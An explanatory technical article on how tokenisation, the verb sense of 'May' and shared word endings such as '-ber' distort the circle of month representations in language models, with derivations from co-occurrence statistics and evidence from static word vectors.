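# How token form affects concept representations in language models: shared word endings and ambiguous month names

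## Tokens, word vectors and the circle of months

A language model is a program that predicts text, and it represents each word as a list of numbers. The lists for related words often fall into orderly arrangements. The months are a standard example. Viewed from a suitable angle, their twelve lists form a ring in calendar order, with December next to January. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained models compute internally, read such an arrangement as evidence that the model has learned the concept of a month as well as the twelve names. But "May" is also a verb, "September" and "December" end in the same letters, and some words enter a model in several pieces. These details can shift a word's position in the arrangement, and a reader may then mistake an effect of English spelling for a fact about how the model represents time.

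### From text to activations

Before a model processes text, a fixed procedure called tokenisation cuts it into units called tokens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) describes three ways to do this. Cutting at every character turns even short texts into long sequences, with 36 tokens for "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Cutting into whole words keeps sequences short, but it requires a very large vocabulary and fails on any word outside it. Subword tokenisation, the compromise usually used in practice, has a vocabulary of many common words, frequent fragments such as "ing" and "cious", and single characters for spelling out anything else. Each vocabulary entry has a number, its token ID, and the model receives text as a sequence of these IDs. The IDs carry no information about spelling, so if "September" and "December" are each one token, their IDs don't indicate that the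 words share an ending.

Tokens need not match the units a linguist would choose. *Between words and characters* (2021) gives the example of "don't". A tokeniser that splits on all punctuation cuts it into three rather senseless pieces, while "do" and "n't" would be a sensible split. In most systems, an algorithm picks the vocabulary from a large body of text. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) describe in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* how the algorithm must balance short strings, which combine freely, against long strings, which shorten sequences. The way a word is split can also depend on the text around it. *Learning to Look Inside* (2021) documents a tweet containing "#4thofjuly", which the tokeniser of BERT, a Google language model, cut into four unrecognisable segments, breaking up "July" because it was in the middle of a longer string. A classifier built on BERT then predicted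 that the tweet's emoji was a red heart, when it was actually the US flag.

The model has a table with one row of numbers, a vector, for every token ID, and looks up the row whenever the token occurs. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,304 entries each. Older methods such as word2vec produce only a table like this. They learn it from co-occurrence, which is how often words appear near each other. Training aligns the vectors of words that frequently occur together and pushes unrelated ones apart. This is based on the distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris put forward in 1954, that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. The resulting word vectors are static, meaning that a word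 has the same vector in every sentence, so "May" has one vector for both the month and the verb.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, starts from the stored vectors and updates them through a stack of layers (26 in Gemma 2 2B). Each layer computes two updates at every position in the text and adds them to the vector there. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the second comes from a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The vector after a given layer is called the activation. In GPT-type models, attention cannot use later text, so the activation at a token depends only on that token and the text before it. After "The month of the year is", the activation at "May" can represent the month rather than the verb. When "May" is the first word of the text, there is no earlier context to show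 which is meant.

Anyone who wants "the representation of December" therefore has to choose a layer and a token position. When a word spans several tokens, researchers usually choose the last one, because the model has not processed the whole word before that point. They often use the last token for prompts too. Karkada and colleagues keep the activation at the last token of each prompt, and *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), a re-examination of the weekday ring, uses the last token of each of 49,678 web excerpts that end in a weekday name.

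### Describing the shape of a concept family

A concept family is a set of words that name the values of one concept, such as the months, the weekdays or the US states. Some families have an order. *Successor Heads* (2023), an early study of such families, examined attention components that turn a member of a sequence into the next one, in sequences such as numbers, weekdays and months. Its experiments suggested that the representations of different sequences share a numeric subspace that stores a token's place in its sequence.

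To describe the shape of a family, let $w_1, \dots, w_{12}$ be the vectors for January to December, all from the same layer and the same kind of prompt. Much of each vector is common to all twelve, since they are all capitalised nouns that appear in dates. Mean-centring removes this common part by subtracting the average vector $\bar{w}$ from each month's vector. This leaves $x_i = w_i - \bar{w}$, which describes how month $i$ differs from a typical month. Centring also removes anything that a context adds equally to every member. *Spokes, not a Ring* uses a mean-centred weekday arrangement as its reference to test whether context moves a weekday around the ring or only shifts it.

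The Gram matrix is the table of inner products between the vectors, with entries $G_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$. An inner product is large when two vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. The squared distance between two months is $G_{ii} + G_{jj} - 2G_{ij}$, so the table determines every distance and therefore the whole shape, up to rotation and reflection. For twelve points evenly spaced on a circle of radius $r$, months $k$ steps apart have the inner product $r^2\cos(30^\circ k)$, which is about $0.87r^2$ for neighbours, zero for months a quarter of a year apart and $-r^2$ for opposite months such as January and July. Each row is the row above it shifted by one place, wrapping around at the end of the year. If one month is off the circle, its row and column break this pattern.

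Nobody can view 2,304 dimensions directly, so researchers plot the family along its principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which the centred vectors spread out most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the earlier ones. Plotting each month by its first two coordinates keeps as much of the variation as a flat picture can. If the months form a ring in calendar order, the plot is a month circle. However, the procedure ranks directions by the amount of variation, regardless of its source. If the members of a family differ more in spelling than in meaning, the first component will reflect spelling, and the structure researchers hoped to see will appear in a later one.

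### The weekday and month circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues made the months a standard case in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Many researchers had assumed that a model stores each concept along a single direction, where position indicates how much of the concept is present. But a ring, such as the cycle of months, needs two dimensions, so Engels and colleagues searched for features that do not break down into one-dimensional parts, without specifying in advance which concepts to look for.

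Engels and colleagues started from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. If a concept occupies a plane, a single dictionary vector cannot cover it, so the dictionary is likely to contain many similar vectors spread around that plane. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped dictionary vectors by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the principal components of the results. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they sorted roughly 25,000 dictionary vectors into 1,000 groups and inspected about half of the groups by hand. One group showed the weekdays in order around a ring, another showed the months, and a third showed the years of the twentieth century. Layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a larger model, also contained weekday and month rings.

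Picking pictures by eye can introduce selection bias, so Engels and colleagues also scored every GPT-2 group on two statistical tests of whether a feature splits into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. The weekday group ranked 9th of 1,000 and the month group 28th. These ranks are high, but the tests alone would not have singled out the months. The rings usually lay in the second and third principal components, because the first reflected how strongly the feature was active.

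In the Mistral plots, words for seasons appeared among the months, and "winter" fell between December and January. This position is hard to explain by spelling, because "winter" shares its final "-er" with September, October and November as well as December, and has no ending in common with January.

For their second set of observations, Engels and colleagues prompted Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B with 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 of the form "Four months from January is", each after a short introductory sentence. They took the activation at the weekday or month named in the question, such as "Monday" or "January", rather than at the end of the prompt. In many layers, but not all, the first two principal components of these activations formed a circle. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the month questions correctly and Mistral 7B answered 125. GPT-2 answered only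 10 correctly even though it has a month circle, so a model can have the circle without being able to do calendar arithmetic.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, later recovered the circle at the same position throughout the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They used a probe, a simple model trained to read a property from activations, within the top five principal components. This is somewhat weaker evidence than an unguided plot, because a probe is trained on each month's correct place on the circle. They also dispute Engels and colleagues' conclusion, based on interventions, that the model calculates with the circle. Karkada and colleagues explain the circle by deriving it from co-occurrence, and Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, find the same circle in word statistics.

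Spelling alone is unlikely to produce a circle of months, because the letters of "March" don't place it between "February" and "April", but it could distort one. Engels and colleagues took their prompt activations at the month's own token. Each layer adds its updates to the existing vector, so anything the token's stored vector holds because of the word's form remains in the sum unless later layers cancel it.

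### One spelling, two meanings

The clearest disturbance comes from spellings with more than one meaning. Karkada and colleagues report that the use of "may" to express possibility, permission or hope perturbs the static vector for "May". They call this polysemy, the common term in machine learning. Linguists reserve polysemy for one word with several related senses, such as the mouth of a person and the mouth of a river, and use homonymy for words of different origin that look alike. "May" is a homonym because the month's name goes back to Latin *Maius* and the verb to an Old English word for being able. "March" is also a homonym, since the month is named after the god Mars and the verb comes from French. "August" is less clear-cut. The month is named after the emperor Augustus, whose title is the same Latin adjective that gave English "august", so the two uses are distantly related. A model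 trained on text alone has no access to etymology. Its vectors depend on how often each use occurs and how different the contexts are, and "may" is a very common verb while "august" is a rare adjective.

Capitalisation affects how often a month name and an ordinary word share a token. Karkada and colleagues lowercased the Wikipedia text before computing their static vectors from it, so "May" and "may" became one word, as did "March" and "march". A tokeniser that keeps capitals normally has separate tokens for the two forms, which limits the overlap to cases such as sentences that open with "May I" and people called May.

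### Shared endings

Shared word endings are the other source of distortion. September, October, November and December end in "-ber", January and February in "-uary", and all seven weekdays in "-day". The ending "-day" should distort the shape least, because mean-centring removes whatever it adds equally to every weekday. Only four of the twelve months end in "-ber", so centring cannot remove that ending's effect. The four "-ber" months are also consecutive, as are the two in "-uary", so spelling would pull together months that are already close in meaning. A cluster of autumn months in a plot therefore does not prove that either spelling or meaning caused it.

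An ending can influence a representation only if information about it gets into the model, and there are three routes by which it might.

Token form could affect the representations of months most directly through a shared final token. If a tokeniser cut two month names so that both ended in the same piece, a last-token reading would begin from the same stored vector for both, and any difference between them would have to come from the earlier pieces through attention. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how models put such split words back together. It artificially splits words that exist as single tokens, such as "table" into "ta" and "ble", and compares the activation at the last piece with the one for the intact word. Month names often can't share a final token, however, because many large vocabularies hold each name as one token. Karkada and colleagues prompt Gemma 2 2B with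 single-token months, and Engels and colleagues treat the month in their prompts as one token in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. There are exceptions, such as the "July" inside BERT's hashtag, and *Successor Heads* leaves gaps in its results where a member of a sequence is not a single token.

Some models take letters as their input, or build a word's vector from vectors for the letter sequences inside it. In these models, "b", "e" and "r" enter the calculation for all four "-ber" months, so the months resemble each other before the model has learned anything about calendars. *Learning to Look Inside* belongs to a line of work that adds character-level information to token-based models to repair damage like that done to "#4thofjuly". Most large language models have no such component.

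A model can know the spelling of a single-token month only by learning it from training text. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), as reported by Zimmerman and colleagues, suggest two sources of this knowledge. First, some characters are associated with particular parts of speech, such as a final "-ly" with adverbs, so a token's grammatical behaviour gives some information about its letters. Second, tokenisers split related strings differently. A name may be one token in a sentence but several fragments in a hashtag or a misspelling, and because the contexts are alike, training can link the whole token to its parts. "September" and "December" could in this way come to share a component for their ending even though their token IDs are unrelated. The strength of this component would have to be measured, but there is some reason to expect it to be modest, since Lee and Lim (2024), also cited by Zimmerman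 and colleagues, found that larger models and more data did not fix language models' weakness at spelling.

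## How an ambiguous word or a shared ending bends the geometry in theory

To recognise a distortion, we need to know the undistorted shape, which Karkada and colleagues derive mathematically for static word vectors. Their derivation uses only counts of which words occur near each other and treats each word as a single symbol, ignoring its letters. The theory accounts directly for a word's second meaning, which changes the counts, but it needs an extra term for a shared ending, which does not.

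### The undistorted circle

Let $P_i$ be the probability that a word picked at random from a body of text is word $i$, and let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a pair of words picked from the same short stretch of text is $i$ and $j$. If words occurred independently of each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from independence for every pair:

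$$M^*_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

It is easier to read in terms of the co-occurrence ratio $R_{ij} = P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$, which is how many times more often than chance the two words occur together. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other kinds of symmetry and write the same entry as

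$$M^*_{ij} = \frac{2(R_{ij}-1)}{R_{ij}+1}.$$

The entry is zero when two words co-occur as often as expected by chance, and it lies between −2 and 2. When $R_{ij}$ is near 1, the entry is close to $\log R_{ij}$, the pointwise mutual information that older methods used.

Word2vec-style training approximately finds the vectors whose inner products best match the entries of $M^*$. In the simplest case, with enough dimensions, the match is exact and $w_i \cdot w_j = M^*_{ij}$. The 12-by-12 block of $M^*$ for the months is then the Gram matrix of the month vectors, which determines the shape they form.

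Karkada and colleagues assume that the ratio for two months depends only on the interval between them, counted the short way round the year. They call this translation symmetry. It implies, for example, that January and February co-occur about as strongly as November and December. If $c_d$ is the entry for two months $d$ steps apart, the row for January reads

$$c_0,\ c_1,\ c_2,\ c_3,\ c_4,\ c_5,\ c_6,\ c_5,\ c_4,\ c_3,\ c_2,\ c_1,$$

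and each later row is the previous one shifted by one place. A matrix with this pattern is circulant.

The months' principal components come from the eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the scale factor is its eigenvalue. For a circulant matrix the eigenvectors are waves. To check this, number the months $1$ to $12$ and try the wave $v_j = \cos(30^\circ k j)$, which completes $k$ cycles in a year. Multiplying the matrix by this wave gives, for month $i$,

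$$\sum_{a=-5}^{6} c_{|a|}\cos\big(30^\circ k(i+a)\big) = \cos(30^\circ k i)\sum_{a=-5}^{6} c_{|a|}\cos(30^\circ k a).$$

Expanding the cosine of a sum also produces sine terms, but they cancel because the months $a$ steps ahead and $a$ steps behind have the same entry. The result is the original wave times a number that doesn't depend on $i$. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue

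$$\lambda_k = c_0 + 2\sum_{d=1}^{5} c_d\cos(30^\circ k d) + c_6\cos(180^\circ k).$$

The sine wave with the same $k$ is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. For $k=0$ the wave is constant, and mean-centring removes it without changing the others. Each $k$ from 1 to 5 gives a cosine and a sine, and $k=6$ gives one wave that alternates in sign from month to month. With the constant wave, that makes twelve, so there are no others.

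A month's coordinate on each principal component is its value in the eigenvector, scaled to unit length, times the square root of the eigenvalue. The pair of waves with $k=1$ therefore places month $j$ at

$$\sqrt{\lambda_1/6}\;\big(\cos 30^\circ j,\ \sin 30^\circ j\big),$$

which traces twelve evenly spaced points on a circle in calendar order. This pair comes first when the association between months fades steadily as the interval grows, because the slowest wave then has the largest eigenvalue. Karkada and colleagues find that an exponential fade fits the months well. In that case $\lambda_k$ is approximately proportional to $1/(1+\pi^2\sigma^2k^2)$, where a larger $\sigma$ means a slower fade. It follows that the twice-yearly waves never have less than about a quarter of the variance of the annual ones. They bend the circle into a saddle in three-dimensional plots, which researchers have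 nicknamed the "Pringle". The saddle belongs to the undistorted shape.

Real counts only approximate this symmetry. Storan and colleagues computed the month matrix from text8, a lowercase sample of Wikipedia with 17 million words, after filtering out the verb "may". Replacing every entry with the average for its interval reproduced the matrix with an $R^2$ of 0.87. The four largest eigenvalues were 2.17, 1.59, 0.88 and 0.76; under exact symmetry, the first two would be equal, as would the next two. The median angle between successive months in the leading plane was 31°, close to the predicted 30°.

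Over a whole vocabulary, $M^*$ has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but a word vector's inner product with itself can't be negative. The word vectors therefore reproduce a version of $M^*$ in which the negative eigenvalues have changed sign. Karkada and colleagues prove that the circle still follows if this version is also circulant, and they find that it is approximately circulant on Wikipedia.

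### Adding a second meaning

Suppose that English spelled the month and the verb differently, so that each had its own row in the matrix. Merging the two spellings adds their counts together. If a share $q$ of the merged word's uses are the month, its ratio with any other word $j$ is

$$R_{\text{may},j} = q\,R_{\text{month},j} + (1-q)\,R_{\text{verb},j}.$$

This follows from the definitions, because the merged word's co-occurrences with $j$ are the sum of the month's and the verb's. Dividing by the merged word's total frequency weights the ratio for each meaning by that meaning's share of the uses.

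For $q$, Storan and colleagues supply an estimate. They kept 3,129 of the 19,115 occurrences of "may" in text8 as the month, which gives $q = 0.164$. The other numbers in this example are invented. Let the month co-occur with "April" six times more often than chance, and let the verb co-occur with it exactly as often as chance. Then

$$R = 0.164\times 6 + 0.836\times 1 = 1.82,$$

and the entry of $M^*$ falls from $2\times5/7 = 1.43$ to $2\times0.82/2.82 = 0.58$. A distant month loses association as well. With an invented ratio of 3 between the month of May and "November", the merged ratio is 1.33 and the entry falls from 1.00 to 0.28.

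The difference between the entries for April and November, which helps to place May in the calendar, shrinks only from 0.43 to 0.30, but both entries drop by 0.7 or more. Month names co-occur with one another well above chance at every interval, so their vectors share a common component, which mean-centring normally removes. If May has much less of that component than the other months, centring cannot remove it completely. When May keeps a fraction $f$ of a common vector $c$, the centred vectors contain $-\tfrac{11}{12}(1-f)\,c$ for May and $+\tfrac{1}{12}(1-f)\,c$ for every other month. This separates May from the other eleven in a direction unrelated to the calendar.

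The size of the effect depends heavily on $q$. With the same invented ratios, the entry for "April" would be 1.11 if half the uses were the month, and 1.38 if nine tenths were. A word such as "august", which is rarely an adjective, should therefore stay close to its place among the months even in lowercase text. So should the capitalised token "May" if a tokeniser keeps it separate from "may".

Merging the two spellings changes only May's row and column of $M^*$. The entry for March and October, for instance, depends on how often each word occurs and how often they occur together, and none of these counts involve May. In the simplest case, where $M^*$ is the Gram matrix, the distances among the other eleven months do not change.

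May can still change where every month appears in a plot. Centring subtracts an average that includes May's vector, so every centred vector shifts by the same amount. The principal components also depend on all twelve points, so an outlier can tilt the plane in which the other months appear. Karkada and colleagues therefore leave May out when they compute the principal components of static vectors.

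A related result comes from Arora, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. They show that the several senses of a word lie in linear superposition within its ordinary vector, which means that the vector is roughly a weighted sum of one vector per sense:

$$w_{\text{may}} \approx \alpha\,w_{\text{month}} + \beta\,w_{\text{verb}}.$$

This was surprising because methods such as word2vec are highly non-linear, and other researchers had tried to represent ambiguity by learning a separate vector for each sense. *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017) describes how the method of Arora and colleagues recovers the senses. Precise sense vectors are hard to learn, so the method finds a set of shared directions, called atoms, and represents each word as a combination of a few of them. The clothing senses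 of "tie" and "bow" should be close to the same clothing atom. Likewise, "may" would presumably combine an atom for dates with an atom for verbs of possibility. Arora and colleagues report that their method represents English word senses about as well as a competent non-native speaker.

The mixture formula is consistent with such a sum but suggests that the weights are not simply $q$ and $1-q$. The ratios mix in exactly those proportions, but the entries of $M^*$ do not, because $M^*$ rises more and more slowly as the ratio grows. In the invented example, only 16.4 per cent of the uses of "May" are the month, yet its entry for "April" keeps 41 per cent of its value and its entry for "November" keeps 28 per cent. The month sense therefore has more influence than its frequency would suggest. No single weight reproduces the whole row, which is one reason to treat the sum as an approximation.

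Both results concern word vectors of an older type. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) proves a similar link between contexts and distances, under certain regularity conditions, for models that learn by predicting tokens. Such a model has a vector for each possible token and scores the current context against each vector. If predictions are accurate, the distance between two of these vectors reflects how different the tokens' typical contexts are. The guarantee is weaker for rare tokens. Wang measures the difference between contexts by the Hellinger distance, whose square runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

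This gives a bound for "may". A share $q$ of the merged word's contexts comes from the month and $1-q$ from the verb. If the month and the verb shared no contexts, the squared distance from the merged word to the month would be $1-\sqrt{q} = 0.60$, and to the verb $1-\sqrt{1-q} = 0.09$. In lowercase text, a token-predicting model should therefore also store "may" much closer to the verb than to the month. This applies to the stored vector, but Karkada and colleagues report that May's distortion fades in the activations of Gemma 2 2B when the prompt makes the month clear.

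### Adding a shared ending

The matrix $M^*$ contains no information about spelling, so an ending has to enter as an addition to the word vectors. The simplest model gives every word that has the ending one extra vector $s$:

$$w_i = m_i + e_i\,s,$$

where $m_i$ is the vector that the counts predict, and $e_i$ is 1 for words with the ending and 0 for the rest. In a real model, $s$ might come from a shared final token or from associations learned in training. To keep the algebra simple, let $s$ be at right angles to all the $m_i$.

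Mean-centring turns $e_i$ into $e_i - \bar e$, where $\bar e$ is the fraction of names in the family that have the ending. All seven weekdays end in "-day", so $e_i$ and $\bar e$ are both 1 and the extra vector cancels. It cancels exactly only if the ending adds the same vector to each name.

Four of the twelve months end in "-ber", so $\bar e = 1/3$. After centring, each of these months has a component $+\tfrac23 s$ and each of the others has $-\tfrac13 s$. The ending therefore adds $\tfrac49|s|^2$ to the Gram matrix for every pair of "-ber" months, subtracts $\tfrac29|s|^2$ for every pair with only one "-ber" month, and adds $\tfrac19|s|^2$ for the remaining pairs. When the months are in calendar order, the "-ber" pairs form a square block in one corner of the matrix.

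Because the four months are consecutive, the block looks much like the pattern of the circle itself. One can calculate how much the two patterns overlap by comparing the indicator "ends in -ber" with an annual wave. The best-fitting wave peaks midway between October and November, where it is 15° from those two months and 45° from September and December. Summing its values over the four months gives

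$$2\cos 15^\circ + 2\cos 45^\circ = 3.35.$$

The correlation is the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their lengths. The squared length is $8/3$ for the centred indicator and 6 for the wave, so the product of the lengths is $\sqrt{8/3\times 6} = 4$. This gives a correlation of about 0.84. Its square is 0.70, so about 70 per cent of the variance of the "-ber" pattern has the same form as the month circle.

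Much of the remainder also resembles calendar structure. A further 19 per cent fits a wave that repeats twice a year, which the theory predicts for the months even without any endings. Only 11 per cent is in faster waves. The same calculation for other groups of months shows how much depends on where they fall in the year:

| Months that share a feature | Annual wave | Twice-yearly wave | Faster waves |
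|---|---|---|---|
| September to December ("-ber") | 70% | 19% | 11% |
| January and February ("-uary") | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| May alone | 18% | 18% | 64% |
| January, April, July and October | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An ending shared by every third month would have no overlap with the circle and would appear as a separate component. A displacement of May alone is also fairly easy to detect, because it spreads over all the waves. The ending shared by "January" and "February" is an intermediate case, with about half as much overlap with the annual wave as "-ber" has.

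Karkada and colleagues study a model in which words have a season as well as yes-or-no attributes, such as gender or plurality. They prove that the seasonal pattern and the attributes occupy subspaces at right angles to each other, so the attributes don't distort the circle. The proof assumes a vocabulary in which every season occurs with every combination of attributes. The difference between "September" and "Sep" would satisfy that condition if every month had a full and an abbreviated form. The proof doesn't cover the ending "-ber", because no spring month has it.

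An ending would stretch the circle along the line from late October to late April. If the undistorted circle has radius $r$, the variance along each of its two axes, summed over the twelve months, is $6r^2$. The ending adds about $1.87|s|^2$ along the axis of the best-fitting wave. If $s$ is half as long as the radius, the variance along that axis rises by only 8 per cent, which would be hard to see in a plot.

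The gaps between neighbouring months are more sensitive. The ending leaves distances among the four "-ber" months unchanged but adds $|s|^2$ to the squared distance between any of them and a month without the ending. On a perfect circle, neighbours are $0.52r$ apart. If the length of $s$ is again half the radius, the gap between August and September grows to $0.72r$, while the gap between September and October stays at $0.52r$. The gap between December and January would also widen, and would widen more if "-uary" adds its own vector. Part of the increase is at right angles to the circle, so one would need to measure these distances in the full space.

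Because of translation symmetry, one possible test is to compare pairs of months at equal intervals. If October and November are closer together than March and April, something other than the interval is affecting them, though not necessarily spelling. The leading eigenvalues that Storan and colleagues measured, 2.17 and 1.59, describe a stretched circle even though they come from whole-word counts, which shared endings don't affect. Historical events can also break the symmetry. Karkada and colleagues attribute kinks in the curve for historical years to the many Wikipedia articles about the two world wars. In principle, one could estimate $s$ from words that aren't months, such as "timber" and "number", which share the ending but are unrelated to autumn.

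### What seasonal words can repair

The derivation so far relies on co-occurrences between months. Karkada and colleagues tested how much the circle depends on them by setting every month-month entry of $M^*$ to zero, as if the months occurred independently of each other. In the idealised case, with enough dimensions, the vectors would reproduce these zeros and the circle would disappear. But actual word vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and vectors of 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the correct order. Their inner products also closely matched the original month-month entries, which the calculation had not used. The principal component analysis in this experiment excluded May.

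The explanation is that many other words also have a season. "Ski" co-occurs more with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word $i$ a preferred time of year $t_i$ and letting its frequency vary with the date $t$:

$$P(i\mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ is largest at zero and falls off symmetrically. If two words depend on each other only through the date, averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence ratio that depends only on the difference between their preferred times. Translation symmetry is then a consequence of the model and no longer a separate assumption.

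The model also explains why the geometry is robust. When $N$ words have a season, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves and the gaps between them grow in proportion to $N$, but the twelve months always account for only 144 matrix entries. If the seasonal vocabulary is large, changing those entries has a negligible effect on the leading eigenvectors, and therefore on the word vectors.

Two further experiments support this account. Karkada and colleagues built a small matrix from the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the month-month entries set to zero, and recovered the months in order. They could not recover the order with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season. Adding more non-month words improved the reconstruction, and it improved faster with the 100 most seasonal words than with random ones. They chose the seasonal words by their association with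 the month vectors, so this experiment shows that the rest of the vocabulary contains information about the months' order, but a researcher needs the months to find it.

Prieto and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. They trained a network to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage and then rebuild it. "Christmas" and "summer" aligned with the months they accompany, so "December" helped the network to reconstruct "Christmas". When they relaxed the compression, the months' vectors moved towards right angles with each other and the circle disappeared. Their circle therefore depends on compression, which forces words with related patterns to share dimensions. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the circle depends on limiting the number of dimensions only when the month-month entries are missing. Otherwise, it also appears in vectors with as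 many dimensions as the matrix requires.

The equations of Karkada and colleagues suggest that seasonal words would not restore "may" to its place among the months. This is an inference; the paper does not claim that they would. Removing month-month entries leaves May's entries with "ski", "beach" and every other non-month word intact. Ambiguity, however, changes all of these entries, because the mixture formula applies to the whole vocabulary. The words that could have corrected May's position are therefore linked to it only through counts that the verb has diluted.

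The eigenvector equation makes this more precise. If $v$ is a seasonal wave over the whole vocabulary and $\lambda$ its eigenvalue, May's coordinate is

$$v_{\text{may}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j M^*_{\text{may},j}\,v_j.$$

Every term in this sum contains an entry from May's row. In the corresponding sum for March, only one term out of thousands involves May. With a large seasonal vocabulary, May's ambiguity should therefore have little effect on the other eleven months, but it should still affect May.

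The dilution is strongest for words with a weak seasonal association, which are presumably the majority. Suppose such a word co-occurs with the month of May 1.5 times as often as chance (another invented figure) and with the verb exactly as often as chance. Its entry with May falls from 0.40 to 0.08, a loss of about 80 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for "April" in the earlier example. If the verb has no season of its own, it weakens May's seasonal signal without favouring another time of year. May should then keep roughly the right angle on the seasonal circle but move towards the centre. It should also stand apart from the other months in the direction they have in common.

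The experiment with ten seasonal words is compatible with this prediction. Karkada and colleagues included May in that analysis and still recovered the order of the months, which depends on May's angle, not its distance from the centre. But the ten words were strongly seasonal, so dilution was at its mildest, and the result is only weak evidence about the full vocabulary.

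## Evidence from word counts and static word vectors

Static word vectors depend only on which words occur near each other in the training text. If the vector for "may" is out of place among the vectors for the other months, the cause is either the text or how researchers prepared it. Static vectors are therefore useful for testing the theory's prediction about an ambiguous month.

### The words around "may"

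Oomoto, Oikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Polysemy Detection in Distributed Representation of Word Sense*, looked for ambiguous words by measuring how well a word's vector agrees with those of its neighbours. They trained word2vec with 200 dimensions on FIL9, a lowercase corpus derived from Wikipedia. They considered only the 1,000 most frequent words, whose vectors are the most reliable. For each word $w$ they found the four words $a_1, \dots, a_4$ whose vectors make the smallest angles with it, and calculated the "surrounding uniformity":

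$$SU(w) = \frac{|w + a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4|}{|w| + |a_1| + |a_2| + |a_3| + |a_4|}.$$

The score is 1 only if all five vectors point the same way. It is easier to interpret using the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the five vectors have equal lengths and the average cosine over their ten pairs is $\bar c$, the score is $\sqrt{(1+4\bar c)/5}$.

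"May" scored 0.8917, while the other eleven months scored between 0.9802 and 0.9817. On the equal-length assumption, the average cosine is about 0.74 around "may" and 0.95 around the other months. But this comparison exaggerates the effect of ambiguity, because the nearest neighbours of "may" are the auxiliary verbs "can", "should", "might" and "will", and auxiliary verbs have looser neighbourhoods than months. The eight other auxiliaries that Oomoto and colleagues list score between 0.918 and 0.929.

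Their statistical test allows for this by comparing each word with its own neighbours. It flags a word as ambiguous if its score is more than three standard deviations below the neighbours' average. For "may", the neighbours' average is 0.9232 and the standard deviation is 0.0038, so the cutoff is 0.9118. "May" scores about eight standard deviations below the average. This is a large gap, but four scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so it can't be converted into a reliable probability.

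The lists of neighbours for the other eleven months contain only months, but "may" is not in any of them, even those for April and June. It is also missing from the lists for the other eight auxiliaries. "May" is therefore nearer to the verbs than to the months, but on the edge of the verbs' group. Oomoto and colleagues describe its position as between the two meanings and closer to the more frequent one, which agrees with the mixture formula.

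The test did not flag "march" or "august". "August" came closest, with a score of 0.9802 against a cutoff of 0.9793. Oomoto and colleagues suggest that an encyclopedia rarely uses "march" as a verb or "august" as an adjective. The result fits the theory's prediction for a rarely used second meaning, but a test based on four neighbours might also miss a small shift.

The test is not specific to homonyms, either. It flagged "mark" and "bill", which are both names and ordinary nouns, but also "james", which human judges considered unambiguous. Oomoto and colleagues suggest the James River as the reason, but "james" comes before "river" in only 202 of its 27,678 occurrences, which seems too rare to move the vector enough. The test agreed with the judges on 22 of 24 words, but Oomoto and colleagues had chosen all 24 for having sensible neighbours and fairly high scores.

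The same lists provide a baseline for judging the effect of shared endings. October, November and December each have the other three "-ber" months among their four nearest neighbours. Word2vec treats each word as a single symbol, so spelling cannot have caused this. A researcher who found the same neighbours in a model with access to letters could easily attribute them to the ending, even though the pattern can arise from how the words are used in text.

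### Leaving May out of the components

Karkada and colleagues used a much larger corpus, the English Wikipedia of November 2023. They converted it to lowercase and discarded articles of fewer than 200 tokens, leaving 3.37 million. They kept only the 25,000 most frequent words, which reduced the corpus to 2.72 billion tokens. They counted pairs of words up to 16 positions apart, giving adjacent words a weight of 16 and reducing the weight by one for each further step. They computed the vectors directly from the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix.

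For the month circle, they calculated the principal components from the eleven months other than May, which keeps the verb "may" from distorting the plot. Suppose all twelve months belong on a circle of radius $r$, but the verb has moved May a distance $D$ at right angles to the circle's plane. After centring, the squared deviations sum to $6r^2$ along each axis of the circle and $\tfrac{11}{12}D^2$ in the direction of May's displacement. If $D$ is more than about $2.6r$, that direction becomes the first principal component. A plot of the first two components would show May far to one side and the other months in a line, with their circle seen edge-on.

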